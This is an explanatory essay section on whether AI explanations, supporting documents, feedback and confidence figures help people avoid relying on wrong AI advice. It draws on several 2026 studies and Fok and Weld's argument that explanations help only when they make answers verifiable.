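In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 online participants eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false, a certainty figure and the two documents behind the verdict, which participants could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third had no explanation. Participants chose to use the verdict or do more research.

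| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so explanations did not noticeably increase overreliance here. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation 3.88 and 3.80 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.32 in the group that saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

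Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the explanations in 51.8%, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that gave links to outside websites, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Evidence seems much more likely to be read when people can open it with one click on the same screen.

Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Participants without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than those with one (55% and 57%). Skipping documents saves time if the explanation describes them accurately, but readers who skip them can't notice when it doesn't.

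Every group had access to the documents, so the study can't measure how much the documents reduced overreliance. Even with them, people used about 36% of the wrong verdicts. People also didn't always judge the documents well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

Warren and colleagues also report that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to use its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.425. But the paper gives negative correlations within all three groups. Those can't combine into a positive one unless the groups differed considerably in both trust and reliance, and they didn't, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. If 0.425 is correct, trust accounts for only 18% of the variation in reliance, which again suggests that asking people about trust can't replace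 observing their decisions.

### Finding out when the advice was wrong

People can learn to ignore bad advice if somebody tells them it was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, and others always for the wrong one.

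When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, participants couldn't tell the two apart, and the unhelpful assistants persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful ones.

Recruiters who use the invented screener get no such feedback about the applicants they reject. The employer could provide some during training by including test CVs with known answers, then showing recruiters which bad recommendations they accepted. Feedback alone may not be enough. Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues learned after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still made them rely more on the AI.

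### Explanations that people can check

Explanations sometimes help people make better decisions with an AI's advice, but usually don't. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it makes the advice easier to verify. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. To check this without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, but if the AI draws the route, they only have to trace it. They can then accept good answers quickly and spend their effort on the rest.

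The same form of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a reliable encyclopedia saying so, the reader can accept the answer without checking further. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still doesn't know whether the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight may faithfully show which words led the model to its answer, but it can also make a wrong answer look reasonable.

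Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that benefit. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld sorted them, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

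The law-school questions show this weakness. Fok and Weld had classed the written reasons in an earlier logical-reasoning experiment by Bansal and colleagues as not allowing verification, yet written reasons helped greatly in the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. The newer explanations may have set out the argument more clearly, so that students could check each step against the question, which would fit the proposal. But if people call an explanation checkable only after seeing that it helped, no result could count against the proposal. Researchers should first measure how quickly and accurately people can tell right answers from wrong ones with each explanation, and then test whether those measurements predict how much the explanation helps.

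The visual puzzles also fit the proposal poorly, because a student can in principle compare a written explanation with the picture. Fok and Weld could answer that verification must be easy as well as possible, and that translating sentences into shapes takes effort. The remaining evidence fits the proposal better. People cannot use a student's study habits to check an argument that the student will pass a course, and explanations of such predictions did not improve accuracy. In the fact-checking study, people could check the verdict against documents, and they used these more than anything else.

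A confidence figure can help people catch mistakes by directing them to the cases that deserve a second look, though it doesn't prove an answer right or wrong. In the puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if they had used the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far more probable than its second, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any group of students. This rule still needs a fresh test because they calculated the result from answers they had already collected, and it would fail on tasks where the AI is confidently wrong.

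The proposal is a good guide to designing explanations, though not yet an established law. A recruiter can check whether a CV meets the advert's requirements, but not whether the applicant will be good at the job. In the payroll applicant's case, the most useful display would put the requirement for "experience with payroll software" next to the line of her CV that lists five years of it, so that a recruiter could overrule the rejection in seconds.

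This display would work even if the screener had never used either line, which is why Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. Their view holds for the recruiter, but an applicant whose rejection stands still needs to know the real reason for it.
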